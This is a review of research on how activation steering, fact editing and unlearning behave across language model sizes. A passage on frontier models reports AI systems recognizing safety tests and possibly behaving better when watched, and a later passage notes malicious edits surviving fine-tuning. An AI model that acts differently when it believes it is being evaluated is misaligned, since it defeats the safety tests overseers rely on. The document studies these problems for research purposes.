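Ali also worked on *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which did vary the steering strength and found no loss of effect. The team steered the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 towards personality traits and safety-related behaviours such as honesty and power seeking. They searched for the best layer in each model, then tried strengths from −10 to +10.

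On two-option questions, the largest gain in matching answers was the same in both models. Matching answers increased at steering strengths up to +2 in the smaller model and +6 in the larger one. Stronger steering was counterproductive, and at high enough strengths the models wrote gibberish. On 540 questions closer to what users might ask, the steering vectors made no obvious difference in either model, though the smaller one lost coherence much faster as the strength rose.

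Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage from steering better, but one of their tests suggests the opposite. They steered an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model at a strength of +2 and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With vectors built from five or more examples, the smaller model scored 2% to 4% above its unsteered level, while the larger one scored 7% to 14% below. With a vector built from one example, the smaller model's score fell by 31% and the larger one's by 60%. Apparently a large model can keep writing coherently while getting more questions wrong. The coherence scores also came from an unsteered copy of Llama 3 70B, which may have given higher scores to text in its own style.

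The one-example result suggests another explanation for the Gemma test, whose vectors also came from a single pair. Averaging over many pairs removes noise, and a noisy vector may harm large models more than small ones. If so, the larger Gemma models might have stayed coherent for longer with a vector built from a hundred sentences.

### Less effect and less damage

Steering can have less effect on a large model and do less damage to it for the same reason, which is that the large model is less sensitive to a disturbance of a given size. Suppose a small model begins to show the target behaviour at strength 1 and becomes incoherent at strength 3, while a large model needs three times the strength for each, so 3 and 9. In a test at strength 2, the small model will change and the large one won't. One researcher might report that steering has stopped working in large models, and another that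 large models withstand steering better. At strength 6, though, the large model would behave just as the small one did at 2, so it is equally steerable but needs a higher strength.

Control really is lost if the strength needed for the behaviour rises faster than the strength that causes damage. If the large model began to show the behaviour only at 9 and still became incoherent at 9, no strength would produce the behaviour without incoherence. The ratio of the damaging strength to the strength needed for the behaviour distinguishes these cases, and the units cancel. The ratio is 3 in the small model and in the large model that is merely robust, and 1 in the large model that can't be steered.

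The larger Gemma models resemble the last case. Llama 3 resembles the robust one, since Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally stretched copy of the smaller model's. But they measured strength in raw units, so the threefold difference may not reflect robustness. The Llama 2 study can't distinguish between the cases, because it used only one strength and didn't measure damage.

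### Pythia from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters

The rising trend that Billa reports comes entirely from small models. The largest Pythia model in the study is about the size of the smallest Llama 2 model, so both studies' results could hold if steering improves up to roughly 7 billion parameters and weakens after that. The studies also used different measures, with Billa measuring the probability of a single word in choices such as Europe or Asia and the Llama 2 study measuring refusals.

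Billa also reports that the number of steerable concepts rose with model size, from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 6, 7, 9 and 9 in the others. Billa counted a concept as steerable if, at some layer, the logit lens already gave the right word the top score for more than 10% of the prompts. The logit lens applies a model's final conversion into word scores to the residual stream at an earlier layer, so the count doesn't measure whether steering succeeded. Larger models also answer more of the prompts correctly in the first place, which alone could raise the count.

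The logit lens predicts steering well in models from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In five such models, its correlation with the steering effect across the 23 or 24 concepts was between 0.86 and 0.91. In the smallest Pythia model the correlation was only 0.42, so the first number in the series, 5 of 23, is the least reliable.

Some information did carry over from smaller models to larger ones. Logit-lens accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted which concepts would respond to steering in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is itself still small, with a correlation of 0.85. A low-compute test on a small model may therefore show which concepts are worth trying in a larger one, but it can't be expected to predict the size of the effect.

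### Variation among models of similar size

Steering can be inconsistent even within one model size, which makes differences between sizes harder to interpret. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied contrastive activation addition to 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They used 500 test questions per behaviour to check whether steering raised the score of the answer that matched the behaviour, relative to the other answer. Steering raised this relative score on average but lowered it on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the type of prompt used to create the steering vector.

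An average gain can easily hide answers that moved the wrong way. If 60 answers in 100 move up by 2 points and 40 move down by 1, the average is still a gain of 0.8. The choice of behaviour mattered more than the type of prompt. The share of questions that moved the wrong way was 3% for one behaviour and 50%, no better than chance, for another. A comparison of three model sizes on one behaviour, such as refusal, could have given quite different results on another.

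Braun and colleagues trace much of the variation to the data behind the vector. Steering worked best when the differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer hardly overlapped. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, expressed the lack of overlap as a ratio:

separation = ‖v‖² / (variance of matching activations + variance of other activations)

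Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, and each variance is summed over all dimensions. In six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this ratio correlated with the response to steering at 0.69 to 0.82. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio was high when the averaged vector lay close to that direction. A weak response may therefore come from a poorly estimated vector, even if the model itself is steerable.

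*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045. The two studies probably disagree because they measured separation differently. Bas and Novak used the distance between the two groups of activations without dividing by their spread, so two groups that barely overlap can get the same score as two that overlap almost completely. They also judged free-form writing, which is harder to steer than a choice between two letters. Until this is settled, a team that finds a large model less steerable than a small one should at least check that the activations from its contrasting prompts are equally well separated in both.

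The small-model results look even more modest when steering is compared with plain instructions. Bas and Novak scored answers out of 100 and found that steering slightly beat prompting on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) but did far worse on imitations of public figures (51.4 to 89.1). Adding a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it can't supply biographical facts about someone like Marie Curie. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested 23 methods on two models and found that no activation steering method gave a better trade-off between the target effect and side effects than an instruction in the prompt. Steering's advantage was that users could adjust its strength to get a large effect.

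Controllability also depends on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that increasing steering strength in Qwen-2.5-7B had the clearest effect on broad targets, while finer specifications gained less and behaved less consistently. Steering still has some practical uses. Deshpande and colleagues used steered models to write examples of bad answers for training safety classifiers. For three of four concepts, the best steered examples made better training data than prompted ones, but only 41 of the 136 steering configurations beat prompting.

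Models of similar size also differ. In *Steering off Course*, a paper from the ACL computational linguistics conference, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. One method uses function vectors. The researchers give a model ten worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and average the outputs of selected attention heads. They then add this average when the model gets the task without examples.

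Da Silva and colleagues measured how much of a model's accuracy when given five worked examples each vector could recover. With the default settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of it in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised that to 52%. Task vectors, which replace the residual stream at one layer instead of adding to it, recovered that much in 35% of combinations. The researchers found no clear pattern linking the failures to the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabularies or other design features.

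Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, and less consistently in the smaller ones. The third method, DoLa, compares the word probabilities at an early layer with those at the last layer in order to favour true answers. The original results covered only the first generation of Llama. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa helped that generation and Pythia but did little or nothing for the other families, so the original results were misleading about other small models as well as large ones. It lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

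Even when steering works, the vector's direction may have little to do with it. Shih and colleagues compared the function vector for a task with other vectors of the same length, using a scale that measures progress towards the right answer. In a Llama model, the correct vector scored 0.82 and four others scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the correct vector scored 0.54, but three of the comparison vectors scored higher, between 0.61 and 0.67, and only a random vector scored clearly lower, at 0.18.

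### Steering in frontier models

Most of what outsiders know about steering in frontier models comes from the companies that make them. The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplified it. The chatbot then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* recalls that the chatbot often tried to change the subject away from the bridge and sometimes briefly succeeded.

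Golden Gate Claude showed that a single feature could dominate the conversation of a model then near the frontier. It didn't show how precise the control was, and making a model enthusiastic about a bridge is an easy target because the effect doesn't have to be restrained. Durmus and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, tried using such features for a more useful task, reducing social bias. Da Silva and colleagues cite that study as evidence that targeted steering often causes unpredictable behaviour and harms general capabilities.

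More recent work suggests that linear steering still has some effect on frontier models. Billa reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence the model's behaviour. But Anthropic doesn't disclose the model's size, and without the same test on a smaller Claude model, nobody can tell whether this influence grows or shrinks with size.

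Laboratories have a practical reason to want steering to work, because evaluation awareness undermines their safety tests. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* quotes the outside evaluator Apollo Research, which reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized many of its test environments. In February 2026, Apollo said that Claude Opus 4.6 had rarely deceived, but couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report that accompanies a release) describes how researchers tried to get around the problem. They suppressed internal representations connected with recognizing a test, then looked for an increase in bad behaviour, which they found in some of the tests.

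Results like these are hard to interpret without knowing how well the steering worked. If a steered model behaves no worse, it may be trustworthy, or the vector may have been too weak to stop it from treating the situation as a test. If it behaves worse, the steering may have revealed how it acts when it doesn't treat the situation as a test, or may have damaged the model in some general way. Comparing the results with those from random vectors of equal length helps detect general damage, but not a vector that is too weak. If steering becomes less effective as models get larger, this would be a particular problem, because weaker steering would make a model look safer.

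Heidari and colleagues give some reason for concern, since both of their 32-billion-parameter models responded less to steering, or less predictably, than the smaller ones did. Outside researchers could look for a decline in open models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but none of the size comparisons described here goes beyond 72 billion. Many of the largest open models would also complicate the comparison, because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so researchers would have to decide which number counts as its size.

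## Editing facts in small and large models

An edit stays in the model, unlike a steering vector. Most research on editing has used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When researchers say that an editing method "scales", they may mean that it works in larger models, that it can make thousands of edits in one model, or that it survives a more realistic test. There is plenty of evidence on the number of edits and on realistic tests, and most of it is unfavorable to the early methods. There is little evidence on model size, and it comes mainly from a different kind of method.

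### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Locate-then-edit methods search for where a model stores a fact, then change the weights there. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing to locate facts. The first run recorded the model's activations on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". A second run added noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer, "Seattle". A third run kept the noise but restored the original activations at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" became more probable again, those activations carried information about the fact. Over 1,000 statements, restoring the MLP blocks in the middle layers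 at the last token of the subject's name had the clearest effect.

An MLP block ends by multiplying a vector k by a matrix W. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. The input k is the key, which represents the subject, and the output v = W·k is the value, which encodes the model's information about that subject.

Suppose a researcher wants to edit the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The researcher first finds the tower's key, k\*, by running the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower" and averaging the vectors that enter W at the last token. Without changing any weights, the researcher then searches for a new value, v\*, an output vector that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.

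The last step replaces W with a matrix W′ that returns the new value for the tower's key, W′·k\* = v\*, and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v\* − W·k\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a matrix that summarizes which keys are common, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added term is one column vector times one row vector, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves v\*, as required. For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction of the full edit:

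fraction = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

If the fraction for the Louvre's key were 0.03, the key's output would move only 3% as far as the tower's, and the model would probably still place the Louvre in Paris. At 0.6, the model might place both the Louvre and the tower in Rome.

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, efficacy tests whether the model answers "Rome" to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization tests other wordings, such as asking where a tourist would find the tower. Locality tests whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris. Some studies add portability, which tests whether the model gets the edit's implications right, such as that the tower is now in Italy. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so the model would need a second edit to name the Eiffel Tower when asked for Rome's famous tower.

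### The early success rates

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts, making one edit at a time. An edit counted as effective if the false answer became more probable than the true one, even if the model would have written neither. The locality score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remained more probable than the false one.

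| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Locality before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 83.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of one GPT-J layer was just as effective, but locality fell to 10.3%, so ROME's main advantage was precision. The larger model generalized slightly better and lost slightly more locality. Both models are small, and the comparison gave no reason to expect trouble in larger models.

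### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Causal tracing, which is meant to show where a model stores a fact, was a poor guide to where to edit individual facts in GPT-J. Earlier edits to GPT-2 XL had, on average, generalized best in the middle layers that tracing identified. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this pattern held for individual facts by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and editing them at nine layers. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts traced to that layer. But the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

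In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Most of the variation probably comes from the last layer tested, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer. That left little for tracing to explain. Even so, ROME can insert a new fact at almost any depth in GPT-J, regardless of where tracing locates the old one.

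Later work supports this. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) cited the result as a reason to search for the best layers again, and chose layers 2 to 4 in GPT-J, where an earlier method had used layers 3 to 8. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one location at a time in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including 160 locations in Llama 3 8B. Nearly all the locations gave almost perfect efficacy, but the choice mattered more for other measures. Editing early layers gave the best generalization, while editing later layers did less damage to the model's general abilities. The best compromise was layer 22 of 32 in Llama 3 but layer 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

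A team therefore can't find the right layer to edit in a large model by tracing some facts. It has to search for the layer, as with steering, and searching the 80 layers of a 72-billion-parameter model takes a lot of compute.

### More realistic tests

Most published success rates come from a lenient test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared it with a more realistic test, ordinary question answering, in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The lenient test asks the exact question used in the edit. As the model produces each token of its answer, the test gives it the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. It also cuts the answer off at the correct length and gives credit for partial matches. In the realistic test, they put ordinary instructions before the question, let the model write until it stopped on its own,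 and had another model judge the result.

Researchers edited one fact at a time, using two older datasets and QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions from standard question-answering tests. On QAEdit, they edited only answers the model had got wrong. Average efficacy on QAEdit was 95.6% in the lenient test and 38.9% in the realistic one. On CounterFact, one of the older datasets, it fell from 96.5% to 55.7%. Two of the six methods failed almost completely, which lowers these averages. The ROME method did better, and its efficacy on QAEdit in Llama 3 8B fell from 98.7% to 69.1%.

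To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions on Llama 3 8B. With the bare question, ROME scored 98.5% in the lenient test, 96.7% when the model had to continue from its own words, and 95.4% when another model judged the answers. The score fell to 47.8% when the model also had to decide where to stop. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. The model had learned the fact, but users would count that answer as a failure. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* later added an end marker to every new answer, which teaches the model to stop.

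All of this decline happens within the same models, so none of it is an effect of size.

Even an edit that passes the realistic test may be shallow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not".

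After edits with MEMIT, ROME's successor, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary CounterFact prompts and to 69.4% of the negated ones. When the edits themselves were negated sentences, such as "is not English", the model gave the answer that the edit had denied, such as "English", to 81.5% of the ordinary prompts. On another of the four datasets, the model gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts, but it also did so for fewer of the ordinary prompts (77.5%).

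The design of these methods helps explain the failure. They change the model's output at the last token of the subject, where a transformer's vector depends only on the text so far. When the model processes "Darrieux", it hasn't yet reached "is" or "is not", so the edit inserts the same value in both cases, and later layers have to distinguish the two. This is true at any model size, although a larger model's later layers might do better. An unedited model may also give too little weight to "not", so running the same test on facts learned in ordinary training would help show how much of the failure comes from the edit.

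Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 produced the new CounterFact answer 93.4% of the time but judged the corresponding statement correctly only 37.3% of the time.

### Thousands of edits

ROME edits a single fact. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits a whole batch at once and spreads the change over several layers. At each layer it adds this matrix to W:

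Δ = R·K₁ᵀ · (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, R contains the differences between the values those keys should return and the values they return now, and C₀ represents the keys already in use. MEMIT allows small errors on the new facts to keep the errors on old ones small, whereas ROME forces each new key to return exactly the new value.

After the researchers used MEMIT to make 10,000 edits in one batch, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they made the same edits one after another with ROME, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on the unrelated ones. They also report thousands of successful MEMIT edits in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

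In practice, however, corrections arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one edit at a time. Performance declined gradually at first and collapsed after about 1,400 edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, after 1,000 such edits, neither ROME nor MEMIT scored above 0.2% in the realistic test on any of the three models. Even in the lenient test, ROME scored at most 11.4%, so many sequential edits can make a method fail under either test.

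Models of similar size break down after very different numbers of edits. AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT, is designed to change only directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* reports that after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, another question-answering dataset, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 64.5% in Llama 3 8B but only 3.3% in Mistral 7B and 2.7% in Qwen2.5 7B. *ALOE* (2026) reports that in tests of up to 1,301 edits, ROME and MEMIT collapsed in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B but kept working in Qwen3 8B, though ROME badly damaged unrelated answers there. Because families differ this much, comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another would reveal almost nothing about the effect of size.

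### Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters

The best evidence on size comes from fine-tuning, which researchers had long dismissed as a poor way to edit facts. Earlier methods trained the model on each fact until it was learned before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* instead went through all the facts repeatedly, as in ordinary training. For one method, this change alone raised efficacy on 1,000 edits in Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. The paper also trained on several facts at a time and changed only part of one layer, which limited the damage to other abilities.

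They then made 1,000 edits in each of four Qwen2.5 models, at the same relative depth. Efficacy was above 99% in all four, and average scores on five general tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original models' scores. Generalization fell from 83.4% in the model with 7 billion parameters to 77.9% with 14 billion and about 68% with both 32 and 72 billion. The researchers describe the method's performance as stable, which is true of efficacy but not of generalization. With 1,000 questions per model, the 15-point drop is too large to be chance variation in the questions.

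Size may still not be the cause. The researchers searched for the best layer only in the 7-billion-parameter model, then used the same relative depth in the larger ones. Using the same layer number instead gave scores between 65% and 70% in the two largest models, but testing two positions is not a thorough search. More varied training text might also help. For CounterFact edits in Qwen2.5 7B, placing a few random phrases before each training prompt raised generalization from 11.8% to 44.9%.

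In the largest test, the team made 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter model. Efficacy was 99.8% and generalization was 57.6%, while the average score on the general tests fell from 64.8 to 62.5. No earlier editing method had approached this combination of model size and number of edits.

Two rival methods did worse in the 14-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, but much of the loss came from the choice of layer. RLEdit's efficacy fell from 37.3% to 8.9% when the researchers kept the same layer number, but only to 30.5% when they kept the same relative depth. UltraEdit's fell from 44.1% to 12.5% with the same layer number and to 34.2% with the same relative depth. RLEdit's results also depend heavily on the setup, since it scored 54.6% on the same 7-billion-parameter model in the main experiment, even with three times as many edits.

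RLEdit, UltraEdit and fine-tuning are not locate-then-edit methods. The researchers say locate-then-edit methods are impractical to test on much larger models because they require large matrices, such as C in ROME's formula. None of these studies ran the same locate-then-edit method, with the same test, on both a small model and one with 70 billion parameters or more. The largest increase in model size was from 6 to 20 billion parameters, in the original MEMIT paper. Nobody has shown whether ROME's or MEMIT's successes carry over to very large models.

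### Damage that builds up

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that editing weights has a more basic limit. The researchers compare the disturbance from an edit with the natural variation in a model's activations, which differs greatly between directions:

R = (change along a direction) / (typical variation along that direction)

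If an edit moves a vector by 0.1 along a direction where it typically varies by 10, R is 0.01. If the typical variation is only 0.02, the same edit gives an R of 5. If 100 such edits all move the vector in the same direction, R is 100 times as large. The researchers found very uneven variation in models of several sizes and families, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect larger models to be more fragile.

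Ren and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is indirect. A direction along which a model hardly varies may also have little effect on its output. During a long series of MEMIT edits, larger disturbances were associated with lower efficacy (rank correlation −0.96). But disturbance and failure both tend to increase with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if something else caused the failures. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20, indistinguishable from zero.

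Their tests are more persuasive. After a full series of ZsRE edits in Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit still had 69.5% efficacy but scored only 8.4% on locality and 8.6% on portability. In a DeepSeek model of the same size that reasons in writing before it answers, ROME's efficacy was 36% for single edits and 1% after a series. Such a model can also recall the old fact while reasoning and revert to it. SCR, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts relevant new facts into the prompt, reached 85% and 90%. As with steering, prompting worked better than intervening on the model, though it made answers slower.

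Ren and colleagues, who tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, conclude that the damage is largely independent of the editing method. That conclusion is too broad because their comparison doesn't include the improved fine-tuning method that handled 100,000 edits. One of their fine-tuning baselines, FT-L, also has a known flaw: it trains on only the last token of each answer. But the improved method wasn't tested for portability, so Qwen2.5 72B may have learned the 100,000 answers without learning what follows from them.

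### Edits after further training

Companies often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting its facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how many edits survive this, mostly by fine-tuning on commonsense questions unrelated to the edited facts. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, reduced efficacy on ZsRE from 96.6% to 66.5% after 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, and from 93.2% to 50.5% after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 7B. A company might therefore have to repeat its corrections after each round of training. Many edits survive, however, and these can include malicious ones that someone inserted before sharing the model.

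Cheng and colleagues say that larger models keep their edits better, but their averages don't show a steady trend. On ZsRE, fine-tuning removed an average of 41% of the edits' original efficacy in GPT-2 XL (the smallest of the three models), 16% in GPT-J and 40% in Llama 2 7B (the largest). The results varied widely between setups.

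## Unlearning in small and large models

Researchers can check an edited fact by asking the model for the new answer. Unlearning only removes an answer, and a model that stops giving it may still hold the underlying knowledge. Results therefore depend on how thoroughly researchers look for that knowledge afterwards. Published comparisons conflict on whether knowledge is harder to remove from larger models, and nearly all the usable evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

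### The forget loss and the retain loss

The surest way to unlearn something is to train the model again from scratch without the forget set. That costs far too much for a large language model, so most methods train the existing model a little further instead. They minimize a sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at predicting the retain set, or if its predictions there diverge from the original model's. A larger λ better preserves the model's behavior on the retain set but usually weakens forgetting.

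The simplest forget loss is the log-probability of the unwanted answer:

forget loss = log p(answer | question)

Ordinary training raises the logarithm of an answer's probability. Unlearning lowers it, which raises the ordinary loss, so researchers call the method gradient ascent. A logarithm has no lower limit. An answer with a probability of one in a million is effectively gone, but pushing it down to one in a trillion still lowers the unlearning loss, so training keeps changing the weights and can wreck the model. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) applied gradient ascent without a retain loss to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had memorized BBC news articles. The model's score on questions about the articles to be forgotten fell from 66 to 0, but its score on the articles to be kept also fell, from 55 to 0.

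Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade as the answer becomes unlikely. It borrows its form from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, but it uses only the bad answer:

forget loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β·r), where r = log(p now / p originally)

The push is 2σ(β·r) times as strong as in gradient ascent, where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and β controls how soon the push fades. At the start, r is 0 and the relative strength is 1. With β at 0.1, the strength falls to about 0.24 when r reaches −20, which happens when each token of a ten-token answer has become about seven times less likely. At r = −50 it is roughly 0.01. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and divides by the length of the answer, so that long and short answers get similar treatment. Refusal training instead trains the model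 to reply "I don't know".

### Suppressing an answer and removing the knowledge

All of these losses act on the model's output. Training can satisfy them by removing the knowledge or by suppressing it in replies to a certain kind of question. Only removal would protect someone whose address the model had memorized, since a determined user will try other ways of asking.

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested unlearning on text from the Harry Potter books by scoring how closely a 7-billion-parameter model could continue passages word for word. The original model scored 99.7, and a model that had never trained on those passages scored 14.5. Unlearning with SimNPO lowered the score to 0, but rounding the unlearned model's weights to 4 bits raised it to 71.3. Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, so most of the text must still have been in the weights. The score of 0 also suggested a problem,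 because a model that had truly lost the passages should have scored about 14.5. Rounding doesn't always restore the text. With the researchers' own method, MASC, the model scored 0.9 both before and after rounding.

### Invented biographies in four small models

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, ran an experiment in which they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. They generated 10,000 fictitious people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They turned these details into short biographies and 60,000 questions, such as which company Natalie Schneider worked for. For one sixth of the people, the training data contained ten times as many biographies per person, worded differently but with the same facts.

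They then trained four GPT-2-style models from scratch on this material, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. The training data included biographies of all 10,000 people but questions and answers about only half of them. By the end of training, the models correctly answered about 80% of the questions about the other half, so they had learned to answer questions using facts that appeared only in the biographies.

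The forget set consisted of questions about either the frequently mentioned people or an equally large group of rarely mentioned ones, and it included no biographies. After unlearning, Krishnan and colleagues tested each fact both by asking the question and by having the model continue the start of a biography up to the relevant detail.

In the smallest model, gradient ascent on employers reduced the question score below 20% for both frequently and rarely mentioned people. Biography completion fell less, and the model retained about 20 percentage points more of it for frequently mentioned people. Unlearning also lowered scores for people outside the forget set, by about 25% on questions and about 10% on biography completion. So part of the loss was in the models' ability to answer questions rather than their knowledge of particular people. Refusal training almost completely separated question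 answering from biography completion, which never fell below 98%.

The gap between the two tests grew with model size, as larger models answered fewer forget-set questions correctly but completed more of the same people's biographies correctly. This pattern held for both gradient ascent and SimNPO when results were averaged over four kinds of fact and three random seeds. At every size, facts about frequently mentioned people were harder to remove.

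Krishnan and colleagues interpret this as hidden retention. They argue that as models grow, information becomes harder to erase completely and the models get better at seeming to have forgotten it. For a privacy request, this is the interpretation that matters, because anyone who started a biography of Natalie Schneider could still get the model to name her employer.

The same result also looks like more precise suppression. The forget set contained only questions, so the loss trained the models to stop answering questions but not to stop completing biographies. A larger model that changed only its answers did what the loss specified, with fewer side effects. In a steering or editing study, researchers would count that as better control. The two readings differ on whether completing a biography counts as a failure to forget or as an ability that unlearning should have left intact. Adding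 the biographies to the forget set at all four sizes would help decide between them. If the larger models then lost the facts as thoroughly as the smaller ones, the original gap would reflect what the forget set contained, not greater difficulty in removing facts from larger models.

The training settings also differed with size. The two smaller models used a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain weight of 20, and the two larger ones used 0.00008 and 25. The larger models therefore received smaller updates with more weight on retention, which could easily preserve more of the biographies. It is less obvious how smaller updates would suppress the questions more thoroughly, so the settings probably don't explain the whole pattern. Even so, the largest of these models has about 200 million parameters, and each was trained on only one kind of text.

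### Common facts in OLMo-7B

The follow-up used a realistic model, OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared close together in that text. China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. They sorted capitals, book authors and a mixed set of Wikipedia facts by frequency, then tried to make the model unlearn either the common facts or the rare ones. In each set, the typical common fact had appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one.

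For the same loss of other abilities, the rare facts disappeared more completely than the common ones. Some common facts seemed to disappear when the model had to write the answer. But when the researchers showed the model the question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true, its score on the common facts stayed above 99% of the original level. Workable settings were also harder to find than in the small models, and many settings broke the model before it forgot anything.

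This experiment covers one model, so it doesn't directly test the effect of size. It still matters for size comparisons because developers often train their larger models on more text. A large model's training data may therefore repeat a given fact more often than a small model's, and that repetition could explain any extra difficulty in removing the fact.

### Two comparisons on Qwen2.5

Two studies published in 2026 compared sizes within the Qwen2.5 family and reached different conclusions. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, introduced a method called PURGE, which uses trial and error instead of a forget loss on fixed answers. To make a model forget Stephen King, they had GPT-4 extract names and titles that identify the author and kept the 50 most descriptive. The model writes several answers to each question. An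 answer earns 1 if it contains none of the listed terms and 0 if it contains any. Each reward is then compared with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

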